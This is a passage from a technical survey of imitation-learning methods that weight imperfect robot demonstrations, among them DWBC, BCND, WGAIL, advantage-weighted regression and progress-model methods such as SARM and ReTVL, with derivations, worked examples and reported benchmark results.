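Here L is the discriminator's loss, and τ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. Moving θ by some distance can reduce the margin by at most K times that distance, where K depends on the feature vectors. If the limit on the distance is less than the largest margin divided by K, the trained discriminator still has a positive margin and ranks every good sample above every bad one.

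Li and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to check on real data, because τ and K depend on the dataset. They verify it in an example with two expert samples, one good supplementary sample and one bad one. The distance there is at most 0.52, below the limit of 1, so the guarantee holds.

But a correct ranking does not ensure good weights. The ratio d/(1 − d) equals e raised to the score, so in this example the good supplementary sample has a weight of about 1.17 and the bad one about 0.61. The bad sample still counts about half as much as the good one. In the theory, WBCU discards every sample whose weight is below a suitable threshold, which would remove the bad sample. Li and colleagues set the threshold to zero in their experiments, so nothing was discarded.

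### Smoothness in the experiments

Li and colleagues add a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss to discourage abrupt changes in its output. The penalty is the squared difference between the gradient's length and one. They tried three penalty strengths on the full-replay and noisy-expert data described earlier, with one expert trajectory per robot. Cloning that trajectory alone scored 38% on the same scale.

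| Penalty strength | WBCU, full replay | WBCU, noisy expert | DemoDICE, full replay | DemoDICE, noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 30% | 66% | 31% |
| 1 | 94% | 64% | 94% | 40% |
| 10 | 93% | 57% | 94% | 49% |

The penalty made more difference to WBCU than anything else in these experiments. Without it, WBCU did far worse than expert-only cloning on full replay, though Proposition 2 would predict a tie. A non-smooth network evidently does something worse than memorise the expert set, which the theory doesn't explain.

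DWBC scored 62% on the noisy-expert data, about as well as WBCU, but its 44% on full replay was hardly better than expert-only cloning. One possible reason is that DWBC averages over the two sets separately. If its discriminator marked all the supplementary data as bad, the single expert trajectory would have 64% of the total weight and a million other samples would share the rest. The policy would then learn mostly from that trajectory, even though almost all of the supplementary data was useful.

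### ORIL and DemoDICE

As Xu and colleagues describe it, ORIL uses a hard filter. It learns a reward that is high for expert-like behavior, then learns a value function from that reward. It gives a sample a weight of 1 if the sample's action has a higher estimated value than the current policy's behavior in that state, and 0 otherwise. So an action unlike the expert's can still count if it leads to expert-like situations later. This may be why ORIL did well on data of mixed quality, where many trajectories are partly good. It did poorly when the supplementary data was mostly random, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of offline reinforcement learning on low-quality data.

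DemoDICE also uses a ratio, but its numerator is a compromise between the expert's distribution and that of the union. Among the distributions that some policy could produce, it is the one that minimises the KL divergence to the expert's distribution plus β times the KL divergence to the union's. If any distribution were allowed, the weight would be proportional to (p_E/p_U) raised to the power 1/(1 + β). With β = 1, a sample whose density ratio is 81 times another's would then get only 9 times the weight.

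The compromise does little harm when most of the combined data is good. On full replay, DemoDICE matched WBCU at 94%. But Xu and colleagues found that DemoDICE averaged only 9 on their mixed-quality data, which they attributed to the pull toward the supplementary set.

### Filtering whole trajectories

*Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) uses neither the PU loss nor the positive share. Its method, PUBC, makes its own negative examples by pairing states and actions that don't belong together, such as a state from the expert's data with an action from another trajectory or a random action. An ensemble of classifiers learns to separate these mismatched pairs from the expert's samples.

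Each classifier then averages its outputs over each trajectory in the mixed dataset. PUBC keeps a trajectory if most of the classifiers put its average above a threshold, set at a dip in the histogram of averages. The kept trajectories become the positive examples for the next round. The rounds end when fewer than 2% of the trajectories switch between kept and discarded. PUBC then trains the policy by behavioral cloning on the kept trajectories, weighting them equally.

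The initial expert set can be very small, typically 0.1% to 0.4% of the data. Wang and colleagues tested PUBC partly on a real three-fingered robot that pushes or lifts a cube. They later obtained records of which policy had produced each trajectory, which allowed them to check the classifications. On the lifting data, PUBC classified 99.2% of trajectories correctly, compared with 69.4% for the standard PU loss and 64.8% for a version that prevents negative risks. Both alternatives used ensembles and trajectory averages, as PUBC did. The resulting policy scored 0.65 out of a possible 1 on lifting, compared with 0.54 for DWBC. On pushing, PUBC scored 0.83 and DWBC 0.81.

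These tests suited a trajectory filter because each trajectory came from a single policy, whereas a human demonstration often contains both good and bad stretches. The robot experiments also used rewards to pick the expert set, the 0.4% of episodes with the highest returns.

PUBC selects for the behavior of one particular expert rather than for good behavior in general. Some test sets contained data from two equally skilled experts with different habits, and PUBC was supposed to reject one of them. On a simulated humanoid, cloning both experts scored 0.69 and PUBC scored 0.85, so avoiding a blend of two styles helped more than the extra data. If a team wants a policy to learn several good ways of doing a task, this filter would discard the demonstrations it needs.

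### Methods without an expert set

Other methods use the same ideas without an expert set. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) applies the PU loss to GAIL. Its method, UID, treats the policy's own samples as the labelled class and the demonstrations as an unlabelled mixture. It assumes that a share m of the demonstrations resembles what the policy currently does. Every demonstration has a weight of 1, and the loss subtracts the policy's samples with weight m. Early in training the policy is poor, so the subtraction should remove the poor demonstrations and leave the good ones as the target.

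With a perfect discriminator, UID's output is 1 − m · p_policy/p wherever this is positive, where p is the distribution of the demonstrations. If the policy matched the whole mixture exactly, the output would be 1 − m everywhere, and the resulting constant reward would give no signal for further improvement. UID therefore depends on the course of training to favor good behavior. The UID paper reports that the method works on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

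In *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) return to the density ratio, although their lead author also developed DWBC. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a discriminator with an extra expert set, weighted samples by d/(1 − d), and discarded those below a threshold. This simple method outperformed established offline reinforcement-learning methods on standard benchmarks, but the comparison was uneven because those methods had no expert set.

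Their main method, IDRL, is meant to obtain the same weights from recorded rewards instead of expert data. It estimates how much more often a better policy would visit each sample than the dataset does. Many of these ratios are zero, so IDRL deletes those samples, estimates the ratios again on the rest, and repeats. In practice, earlier methods of this type estimated only how much more often the better policy would choose an action in a given state. They could therefore give a high weight to the best action in a state that a good policy would never reach, which is harmful when the policy is a neural network rather than a table.

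### Expert data and the positive share

The table shows the weight each method gives to a supplementary sample, or to any demonstration if there is no expert set. It also lists how much expert data the experiments used.

| Method | Weight | Expert data in the tests | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWBC | 1/(1 − d), between 1.11 and 10 | 1 to 70 trajectories | A positive share |
| WBCU | d/(1 − d) | 1 trajectory | A smooth discriminator |
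| DemoDICE | Ratio of a compromise distribution to the union | 1 to 70 trajectories | A strength for the pull toward the union |
| ORIL | 1 or 0, by estimated value | 1 to 70 trajectories | Offline reinforcement learning |
| PUBC | 1 or 0 for a whole trajectory | 0.1% to 0.4% of the data | Complete trajectories |
| UID | 1 | None | A positive share and practice runs |
| IDRL | Estimated visitation ratio | None | Recorded rewards |

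A single expert trajectory is sometimes enough. WBCU did well with one when the discriminator was smooth, and DWBC did well with one on two of four robots.

DWBC's PU loss is lowest when d equals the assumed positive share times p_E/p_S, capped at 1, whatever the true share is. A wrong assumed share therefore multiplies every output by the same factor until some reach the cap. If d were the weight, the factor from too low a guess would cancel when cloning a tabular policy, but with a weight of 1/(1 − d) it does not. The next table gives DWBC's weights when the true share is 10%, ignoring the log π input.

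| Chance that the sample came from the expert | Assumed share 2% | Assumed share 10% (correct) | Assumed share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 0% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the assumed share is too low, good and bad samples get almost the same weight, and DWBC becomes plain cloning with extra emphasis on the expert set. If it is too high, samples that are probably bad get as much weight as samples that are certain to be expert. This does little damage when the good and bad data look quite different, because few samples are then ambiguous.

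The experiments with DWBC fit this pattern. Xu and colleagues always assumed a share of 50%, while the true share in the mostly random datasets ranged from 0.3% on HalfCheetah to 31% on Walker2d. DWBC still had the best average on these datasets, perhaps because random movements hardly resemble an expert's. On the mixed-quality data, where good and mediocre trajectories overlap much more, it no longer outperformed ORIL. An inflated share could explain that result, but Xu and colleagues did not rerun DWBC with a lower one.

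## Weighting without any labels

When there are no scores, rankings or trusted expert, several methods compute the weights from the model being trained. They mostly give more weight to behaviour that is typical of the data under the current model, so they work only if typical behaviour is good.

### Cloning with the previous policy as the weight

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, proposed BCND, the method mentioned earlier that clones the same data repeatedly. The first round has no weights. After that, each sample's weight is the probability that the previous policy gave to the recorded action, so each new policy maximises

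average over the data of π_old(a|s) · log π(a|s)

and then serves as π_old in the next round. Sasaki and Yamashina used five rounds, counting the unweighted one. Some methods for fine-tuning language models use the model's own probability of a token in a similar way.

Suppose the policy is a table and the demonstrators took the good action in 60% of their visits to a state. The first policy takes it 60% of the time. In the second round, the good action has a weighted share of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the bad one 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the second policy takes the good action 69% of the time.

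| Round | Good action in 60% of the data | Good action in 40% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weights) | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |

After k rounds, an action's probability is proportional to the kth power of its frequency in the data, whether the action is good or bad.

The rounds also never change which action in the table is most probable, so a robot that always takes that action would gain nothing from them. BCND is more useful when the policy can't represent two options at once. In continuous tasks, Sasaki and Yamashina used Gaussian policies, which output an average action and a spread around it. If 60% of the drivers steer around an obstacle at +1 and 40% at −1, plain cloning gives an average of 0.20, which is nearly straight ahead. With exact fitting, the next four rounds move the average to 0.39, 0.58, 0.79 and 0.98, so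 the policy then steers almost exactly as the majority does.

### The most common action has to be right

According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, BCND finds the optimal policy only if most demonstrations are optimal. For a tabular policy, this condition is too strict in some cases and too weak in others. If 30% of the samples show the good action and seven different mistakes account for 10% each, five rounds raise the good action's probability to 97%. If instead 60% of the samples are good but split evenly among three variants, and the other 40% all show the same mistake, five rounds raise the mistake's probability to 91%. A neural network would treat very similar variants almost as one action, which reduces this danger, but a consistent mistake still has an advantage when good behaviour varies.

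Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge that BCND can learn a bad action if mistakes are too frequent or too tightly clustered. In their experiments, a simulated expert made three kinds of mistakes: uniformly random actions, Gaussian noise around the right action, and a fixed action of zero. BCND did worst with the fixed action.

Their analysis assumes that a demonstrator acts optimally except for mistakes, which happen with the same small probability ε at every step. It also assumes that the expected reward never rises over time and stays at or above zero after a mistake. Under these assumptions, a learner with error probability ε over T steps earns at least this fraction of what its actions would earn in the states that the demonstrator visited:

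(1/T) · Σ (1 − ε)^t, summed over t from 0 to T − 1

With 1,000 steps and a 1% error rate, the fraction is about 10%. Halving the error rate nearly doubles it, which is the argument for removing even rare mistakes from the policy. The bound is pessimistic because it excludes any reward the learner earns after its first mistake.

The assumption that ε is the same in every state is less realistic. Sasaki and Yamashina expect that in practice the error rate often depends on the state, and leave that case to future work. If drivers make mistakes 5% of the time overall but 60% of the time at one difficult junction, BCND will correct the mistakes almost everywhere but make the policy worse at the junction.

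### How much the ensemble contributes

BCND also uses an ensemble. It splits the data into five parts, trains a policy on each, and averages their action probabilities. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged policy scores at least as well on the weighted objective as its members do on average. Training five policies for five rounds takes about 25 times the computation of plain behavioral cloning.

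Sasaki and Yamashina tested the ensemble and the weights separately on 50,000 samples. They averaged each score over three runs, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.

| Training | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, no weights | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Five policies, no weights | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
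| One policy, weights | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Five policies, weights | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

On average, the ensemble alone helped more than the weights alone, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate gains. One likely reason is that weights computed from a single network repeat that network's errors. If the network fits a state badly, it gives the actions there a low probability, so those samples lose weight and the next network fits them even worse.

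Another experiment compared BCND with methods that need labels or practice runs. The data contained 10,000 samples at each of 20 noise levels, from 5% to 100% random actions, so slightly more than half of all actions were random. BCND still scored 1.06 on Ant, 1.09 on HalfCheetah and 1.00 on Hopper, while 2IWIL scored 1.04, 1.02 and 1.22. Random actions are spread over the whole range, so the expert's action can remain the most common even when most actions are random.

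However, the comparison with 2IWIL is hard to interpret. Sasaki and Yamashina write that they gave a confidence of one to demonstrations with no noise and zero to all others, but the noise levels they list start at 5%. If both details are correct, every demonstration had a confidence of zero.

### WGAIL: weights from the discriminator and the policy

GAIL has a discriminator as well as a policy, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, use both to compute weights. Their method, WGAIL, gives a demonstrated sample the weight

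w(s,a) = [(1/D − 1) · π(a|s)]^(1/(β+1))

Here π is the learner's current policy and β is a constant. The discriminator's output D is high for the learner's own samples, the reverse of d in the earlier sections, so 1/D − 1 is the odds that a sample came from the demonstrations. A sample gets more weight if it looks like a demonstration and the learner is likely to take the same action.

WGAIL derives the formula from a target policy meant to improve on the demonstrators without departing too far from them. This policy maximises the expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the demonstrators. The advantage A(s,a) is how much more return an action brings than the demonstrators' average behaviour in that state. The solution multiplies the demonstrators' probability of each action, p(a|s), by a factor proportional to exp(A/β), and WGAIL uses this exponential as the weight. Wang and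 colleagues prove that this policy is at least as good as the demonstrators in every state.

The advantage is unknown, because the data contain no rewards. Wang and colleagues replace it with log p(a|s), following the work on AIRL. With w = exp(A/β), this makes p equal to w^β. If the learner and the weighted demonstrations visit the same states, a perfect discriminator has the output D = π/(π + w · p). Rearranging gives

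(1/D − 1) · π = w · p = w^(β+1)

and taking the root gives the weight.

Replacing the advantage with log p(a|s) brings back BCND's assumption that frequent actions are good ones. The proof of improvement holds for the true advantage, not for this substitute. Since p = w^β, the ideal weight is p^(1/β). With β = 1, this is the demonstrators' probability of the action, the same weight as in BCND's second round, so a 60% majority becomes 69%. Further updates don't change this weight, whereas BCND sharpens the policy with every round. Wang and colleagues describe their target as a less random version of the demonstrators' policy.

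Training begins with a warm-up in which every weight is 1. WGAIL then alternates between computing the weights and training the discriminator and policy on the weighted data. It stops updating the weights early, because the formula only works while the discriminator can distinguish the learner from the demonstrators.

### WGAIL's results

Wang and colleagues tested WGAIL on demonstrations from checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during reinforcement learning. In one set, half the data came from an optimal checkpoint and half from a poor one. The table gives the robot's final position, where further is better. For 2IWIL, the confidence scores were the checkpoints' rescaled rewards.

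| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAIL | 182 | 190 | 18.1 | 14.5 |
| GAIL, no weights | 114 | 85 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| Plain cloning | 136 | 118 | 12.2 | 1.0 |
| 2IWIL | 130 | 86 | 11.7 | 17.5 |
| Expert | 178 | 196 | 24.7 | 18.6 |

With no optimal data in the mixture, WGAIL scored highest on three robots but did worse than unweighted GAIL on Walker2d. When the weight was 1/D, which uses only the discriminator, the score on Ant with the half-optimal data was 156, so the policy's probability contributed part of the gain. On Atari games, the improvement over GAIL was mostly small. WGAIL scored 1,835 on BeamRider, compared with 1,541 for GAIL, and slightly less than GAIL on Hero.

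Frequency alone can't explain these results. When three checkpoints each supplied a third of the Ant data, the average weights were 0.007 for the worst, 0.141 for the middle one and 0.587 for the best. WGAIL also beat GAIL on Ant when only a quarter of the data was optimal and the rest came from a single poor checkpoint. Both methods failed when 12.5% or less of the data was optimal.

Wang and colleagues suggest that good behaviour forms regular clusters while mistakes differ from one another. Checkpoints fit this description unusually well, because a policy usually acts more randomly early in reinforcement learning than at the end. The weights may therefore have measured consistency, which happened to coincide with quality. WGAIL might well reward a person who always grips a tool in the same awkward way, because that behaviour is also consistent.

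### Two related methods

*Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and Du, 2021) also uses GAIL's reward to weight demonstrations, either by keeping or discarding each one or by giving it a graded weight. This reward is highest for samples that look least like the learner's behaviour. The method therefore relies on the assumption that the demonstrations furthest from the learner are good, which is plausible early in training, when the learner is poor. UID relies on a similar assumption.

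In *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021) combine pseudo-labelling, in which a classifier's predictions become labels for further training, with co-training, in which two models provide labels for each other so that neither learns only from its own mistakes. They say the method needs no strict assumptions about how the noise is distributed. But if most demonstrations are bad, two models trained on them could still agree on wrong labels.

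### Later tests of BCND and WGAIL

In their experiments with UID, Wang and colleagues reran BCND and WGAIL on Ant while lowering the share of optimal data from 50% to about 17%. At 50%, BCND clearly beat plain cloning, and WGAIL did best. Below 25%, BCND did worse than plain cloning, and WGAIL did no better than GAIL. Wang and colleagues explain that when suboptimal behaviour dominates the data, BCND's confidence shifts toward it, so the method gives more weight to the wrong samples.

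They say BCND requires half of the data to be optimal, but their result fits the weaker condition that the good action be the most common. The suboptimal data came in equal parts from three policies, so when the optimal share was below 25%, each of those policies supplied more samples than the optimal one. BCND began to do worse than plain cloning below that same share. The match could be a coincidence, since the three policies may have behaved alike in many states.

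*Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison, using a small optimal set and much more suboptimal data in 24 combinations of robot and dataset. BCND achieved a higher return than plain cloning on the same data in 16 of them. Its largest gain was on a Walker2d dataset, where it returned 2,574 and plain cloning returned 702. On another Walker2d dataset, BCND returned 192 and plain cloning 815, although the suboptimal demonstrations there averaged 4,362.

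BCND won 9 of 12 comparisons when the suboptimal data came from earlier checkpoints, and 7 of 12 when it came from an expert with Gaussian noise added to its actions. The lower figure is roughly what one would expect, because noise that is symmetric around the right action leaves the average action correct, so weighting the demonstrations can improve little.

The same paper includes a test on ten human demonstrations, in which people steered a robot arm to move a nut close to a peg. Wang and colleagues classed two of the ten as optimal. Plain cloning succeeded in 76% of 50 attempts and BCND in 56%. DWBC, which was also given labels for the two optimal recordings, reached 82%. Ten recordings of one task are weak evidence, but they are a reason to doubt BCND when most of the demonstrators are mediocre.

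Wang and colleagues left the ensemble out of these BCND reruns to make the comparison fair to methods with a single policy, although it was the more helpful part in the original experiments. The reruns therefore test only the weighting rule, and they support it less strongly than Sasaki and Yamashina's results, in which weights improved a single policy on all four robots. WGAIL has less outside evidence, because both comparisons have the same lead author as WGAIL. All of the reruns come from papers that propose a competing method.

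### Checking whether the majority is right

If 60% of the drivers in a dataset turn left, the data look the same whether turning left is correct or a mistake. The assumptions behind BCND and WGAIL therefore can't be tested on the demonstrations alone.

A few labels are enough for a rough test of whether the majority is usually right. The team can group similar states, pick 30 groups at random from those in which the demonstrators disagree, and ask someone which of the common actions is best in each. If the most common action is right in all 30, the majority is probably wrong in fewer than 10% of such groups. If it is wrong in several, giving the most common action extra weight is risky, and the team can use the answers as the first data for a method that learns from comparisons.

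BCND produces a complete policy in every round, so a team that can run the robot can also test each round's policy without labels. A falling success rate suggests that the majority is wrong in some important states. Keeping the policy from the best round limits the damage, but that policy may still have become worse in a few states while improving in the rest.

No weighting rule helps if everyone makes the same mistake, such as overshooting the target. Two methods try to correct the demonstrations instead. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) let the robot consider actions close to the recorded one, so it can learn a movement that nobody demonstrated. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to restore noisy demonstrations with a generative model and includes BCND among its baselines. These methods also need an assumption,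 because the recordings alone don't show whether an unusual movement was an error or a skilled response to something the other demonstrators missed.

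## Weighting robot data by measured progress or value

BCND and WGAIL treat common or consistent actions as good ones. A robot recording also contains what happened after each action, which is better evidence of whether the action was good. If the gripper closes on a cup and the cup is on the shelf five seconds later, closing the gripper was probably right. Many recent robot-learning systems estimate how much each stretch of action advanced the task and weight its cloning loss accordingly.

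### From advantage to weight

The approach comes from reinforcement learning. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, wanted an algorithm that needs only supervised learning. They start from data that some policy μ produced and look for a policy π that earns more without moving far from μ. In each state, π should maximise the same objective as WGAIL's target policy:

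Σ_a π(a|s) · A(s,a) − λ · Σ_a π(a|s) · log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)]

The first sum is the average advantage over μ. The second is the KL divergence from the data, and λ sets its price (Peng and colleagues call this constant β). Since the probabilities must add up to one, the derivative at the maximum equals the same constant c for every action:

A(s,a) − λ · log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] − λ = c

Solving for π gives

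π(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/λ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. To train a network towards this policy, one minimises the KL divergence between the two. That is the same as maximising the average of log π(a|s) over the data, with each sample weighted by exp(A/λ)/Z(s). Peng and colleagues leave out Z(s), and the result is weighted cloning with

w(s,a) = exp(A(s,a)/λ)

Omitting Z(s) does not change a tabular policy, because all actions in a state share the same factor. Training a network without it, however, puts somewhat more weight on states where the advantages differ widely.

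In the earlier example, a state has 30 samples of a good action and 70 of a bad one. If the good action leads to a return of 1 and the bad one to 0, the average return is 0.3, so the advantages are 0.7 and −0.3. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 4.06 and 0.55, and the good action's share rises from 30% to 76%. With λ = 5, it rises only to 34%.

### What a value estimate requires

A confidence label can apply to a single state-action pair, but computing an advantage requires rewards, the order of events, and an estimate V(s) of the average return from each state.

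Subtracting the estimate V(s) keeps actions from getting large weights just because they were taken in good states. Suppose two actions lead to returns of 10 and 9 in one state, and 2 and 1 in another. With λ = 1 and no V(s), the better action in the first state gets about 3,000 times the weight of the better action in the second. Subtracting each state's average return, 9.5 and 1.5, gives both better actions a weight of 1.65. When Peng and colleagues removed V(s) from their algorithm, its performance fell noticeably.

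V(s) also has to generalise, because a large network could memorise the return that followed each recorded state. Every advantage would then be zero and every weight would be 1, which is plain cloning. Even with an accurate V(s), an action's advantage still depends on what the demonstrator did next, so a clumsy operator's good grasp may get a low weight because of the fumble that followed it.

On fixed datasets of a million steps with recorded rewards, Peng and colleagues' method matched or beat the policies that had produced the data. Recordings of people steering robots usually contain no rewards. Recent systems therefore train a progress model φ, which looks at camera images and predicts what fraction of the task is complete. The score of an action chunk (a short run of consecutive actions) is the rise in predicted progress:

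r = φ(end of chunk) − φ(start of chunk)

If φ were a true value function and the only reward came at the end, r would estimate the advantage. But an average action has zero advantage even though it usually makes some progress, so the weighting rule has to account for normal progress, which may be slower when a robot aligns a plug than when it crosses the table. *ARS* (2026) therefore keeps or discards chunks using a threshold that depends on how far the task has advanced. A short chunk's score also misses harm that occurs after the chunk ends. A chunk with a poor grip may still score well even if the grip makes the robot drop the cup three seconds later.

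### SARM and T-shirt folding

The simplest progress label is elapsed time, scaled from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that this fails when people work at different speeds. In its T-shirt recordings, the same fully flattened shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

For SARM, annotators instead mark where each subtask begins and ends. Each subtask receives a fixed share of the progress, equal to its average share of the time. Flattening the shirt, for example, always runs from 0.10 to 0.35, and the labels rise evenly in between. One part of the model predicts the current subtask and another predicts progress within it. Chen and colleagues left demonstrations with serious mistakes out of the training data, so they added reversed frames as examples of lost progress.

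Their policy training, called reward-aligned behavior cloning, scores chunks of 25 actions, or 0.83 seconds, and gives each a weight by this rule:

- r above 0.01: weight 1
- r below 0: weight 0
- r in between: weight (r − m + 2s)/(4s), limited to between 0 and 1

Here m and s are the running mean and standard deviation of r. Dividing the loss by the sum of the weights keeps its scale the same. A chunk that makes no progress can still keep a fair amount of weight, such as 0.25 when m and s are both 0.005.

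This score largely measures speed. A demonstrator who flattens the shirt in 20 seconds gains about 0.0104 per chunk and gets full weight, while one who takes 60 seconds gains 0.0035 and gets less. This makes Chen and colleagues' comparison of SARM with a plain speed filter important. They had 200 hours of folding demonstrations from a two-armed robot, including 20 hours of demonstrations completed within two minutes. They fine-tuned π0, a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, in four ways and tested each policy 12 times per task.

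| Training | Folding a flattened shirt | Folding a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All data, no weights | 1/12 | 0/12 |
| Demonstrations under two minutes, no weights | 7/12 | 0/12 |
| All data, weights from an older progress model (ReWiND) | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| All data, weights from SARM | 10/12 | 8/12 |

The speed filter accounts for much of the gain on the flattened shirt, and the remaining difference between 7 and 10 successes could be chance. The difference on the crumpled shirt, 8 successes against none, is too large to be chance. For that task the robot has to judge whether the shirt is flat enough to fold, and the filter had discarded 90% of the data the robot might have learned this from. Chen and colleagues trained only one policy per method, so the results don't show how much performance varies between training runs.

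### Mistakes inside good demonstrations

SARM's labels rise evenly within a subtask, even if the operator fumbles and tries again. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* addresses this with retry-supervised value learning (ReTVL).

In a ten-second demonstration, an operator might reach for a cup, grip it badly so that it slips, grip it again, lift it and put it on a shelf. The demonstration is divided into five two-second chunks. A rule based on steady progress raises the value by 0.2 per chunk. A rule that accounts for retries might lower the value from 0.3 to 0.1 during the slip and raise it again during the new grip. The weights below follow SARM's formula for the middle range, with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, and negative changes get a weight of 0.

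| Chunk | Change, steady progress | Weight | Change, retry recognised | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.75 |
| Bad grip and slip | +0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| New grip | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.75 |
| Lift | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.75 |
| Place | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.75 |

Within this demonstration, the steady rule is the same as plain cloning, and a fifth of the training weight goes to actions that let the cup slip. The retry rule removes the slip and keeps the recovery, which a robot needs when its own grip fails. Discarding the whole demonstration would remove the recovery along with the slip.

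ReTVL learns such drops from one kind of mark, the moment when a correction starts, where it assumes the value is lowest. Training compares pairs of moments within 2.4 seconds on either side of the mark, and the moment further from the mark should have the higher value. The loss is −log σ((V₁ − V₂)/0.1), where V₁ is the value that should be higher, V₂ is the other value, and σ is the sigmoid function. Pairs close to the mark count for more. Frames elsewhere in successful demonstrations have elapsed time as their target, which keeps the overall scale. Writing a drop directly into the numerical targets worked less well. On new recordings, that version valued the moments before a mistake above the retry in 49% of cases, compared with 74% for the version trained on comparisons.

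*Beyond Monotonic Progress* tests the weights on a real robot arm, with 80 demonstrations for picking up a spoon and 200 for each of the other tasks. The middle column shows results for the same weighting rule with a value model trained only on the time left until success. Each policy had 20 trials per task.

| Task | No weights | Time-based value | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a spoon on a plate | 12/20 | 13/20 | 17/20 |
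| Stacking three blocks | 9/20 | 16/20 | 19/20 |
| Folding a towel twice | 10/20 | 13/20 | 16/20 |
| Putting an object in a drawer | 2/20 | 8/20 | 12/20 |
| All four tasks | 33/80 | 50/80 | 64/80 |

ReTVL beats the time-based value by only three or four successes on each task, but over all 80 trials a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.015). The weights also changed as intended. On separate annotated recordings, switching from the time-based value to ReTVL lowered the average weight of harmful chunks from 0.54 to 0.11 and raised that of recovery chunks from 0.44 to 0.64.

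The marks cover only mistakes that the operator noticed and quickly corrected. Annotators left out collisions, failed corrections, and long detours such as picking up the wrong object, so ReTVL gets no direct supervision on any of these.

### Commands that the robot could not follow

Another recent method, command-state discrepancy weighting (CSDW), needs no progress model. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State-as-Action*, give extra weight to moments when the commanded position moves ahead of the actual one, because they take this gap as a sign of deliberate effort. The gap appears, for example, when an operator pushes a plug into a socket and the socket resists.

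For each gap, CSDW looks ahead in the recording to see whether the operator kept up the request and whether the robot eventually moved. A push that the operator holds keeps its full effort score even if the robot doesn't move, and one that the operator soon abandons loses most of it. The weight of a frame is

w = 1 + γ · [½ · delayed progress + ¼ · sustained effort + ¼ · changes in effort]

with the bracket limited to between 0 and 1. The weight is never below 1, so CSDW cannot remove a bad sample, only make others count more. The loss is also not divided by the sum or mean of the weights. If the average weight is 1.5, the loss is half as large again as with equal weights, which in plain gradient descent acts partly like a higher learning rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of the weights' distribution.

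CSDW was tested on a two-armed robot, with 30 or 35 trials per task. The first column of results comes from training on the positions the robot reached instead of the commands it received.

| Task | Demonstrations | Positions, no weights | Commands, no weights | Commands, CSDW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a cable | 482 | 25.7% | 60.0% | 94.3% |
| Join two connectors | 1,044 | 0% | 33.3% | 73.3% |
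| Move a soft package | 151 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

The gains are large when the robot has to push against resistance and negligible otherwise. On the cable, switching from positions to commands helped as much as adding the weights, so a team should check whether its recordings contain positions or commands before tuning the weights.

CSDW identifies important moments regardless of how well the operator handles them, so it would also give extra weight to moments when an operator keeps pushing a misaligned plug. Li and colleagues didn't test it on demonstrations of deliberately mixed quality. For such data, it would make more sense to use CSDW alongside a quality score than in place of one.

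### Grana and three levels of weight

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) return to measuring progress in *Grana*, which covers assembly tasks that last several minutes. Their model takes a list of subtasks in plain language, selects the unfinished one and estimates its progress p. With k of K subtasks complete, the progress of the whole task is (k + p)/K. If the robot drops a screw halfway through the seventh of nine steps, progress falls from 6.5/9 to 6/9 because the six finished steps still count.

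Each weight is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the change in progress from one frame to the next, and the loss is divided by the sum of the weights. A person's action gets full weight if it advances a subtask fast enough to finish it in about 9.5 seconds, while the limit for the policy's own actions is about 6.7 seconds. Only a clear fall in progress gives a weight of 0.

Cao and colleagues first trained a policy on 20 demonstrations per task, which succeeded in 25% of attempts. In the first round they added 12 trajectories collected by DAgger, a procedure in which the policy acts and a person supplies corrections. In the second round they replaced those 12 trajectories with 12 successful runs of the best policy so far. Each success rate comes from 12 trials.

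| Task and round | No weights | SARM2 weights | Grana weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model airplane, round 1 | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Model car, round 1 | 42% | 42% | 58% |
| Model airplane, round 2 | 50% | not tested | 75% |
| Model car, round 2 | 42% | not tested | 67% |

Grana had two or three more successes each time, and 31 out of 48 overall compared with 21 out of 48, which is borderline evidence. The second round is more interesting because every new run had succeeded. Filtering by outcome would have kept them all, so any gain must come from differences within the runs.

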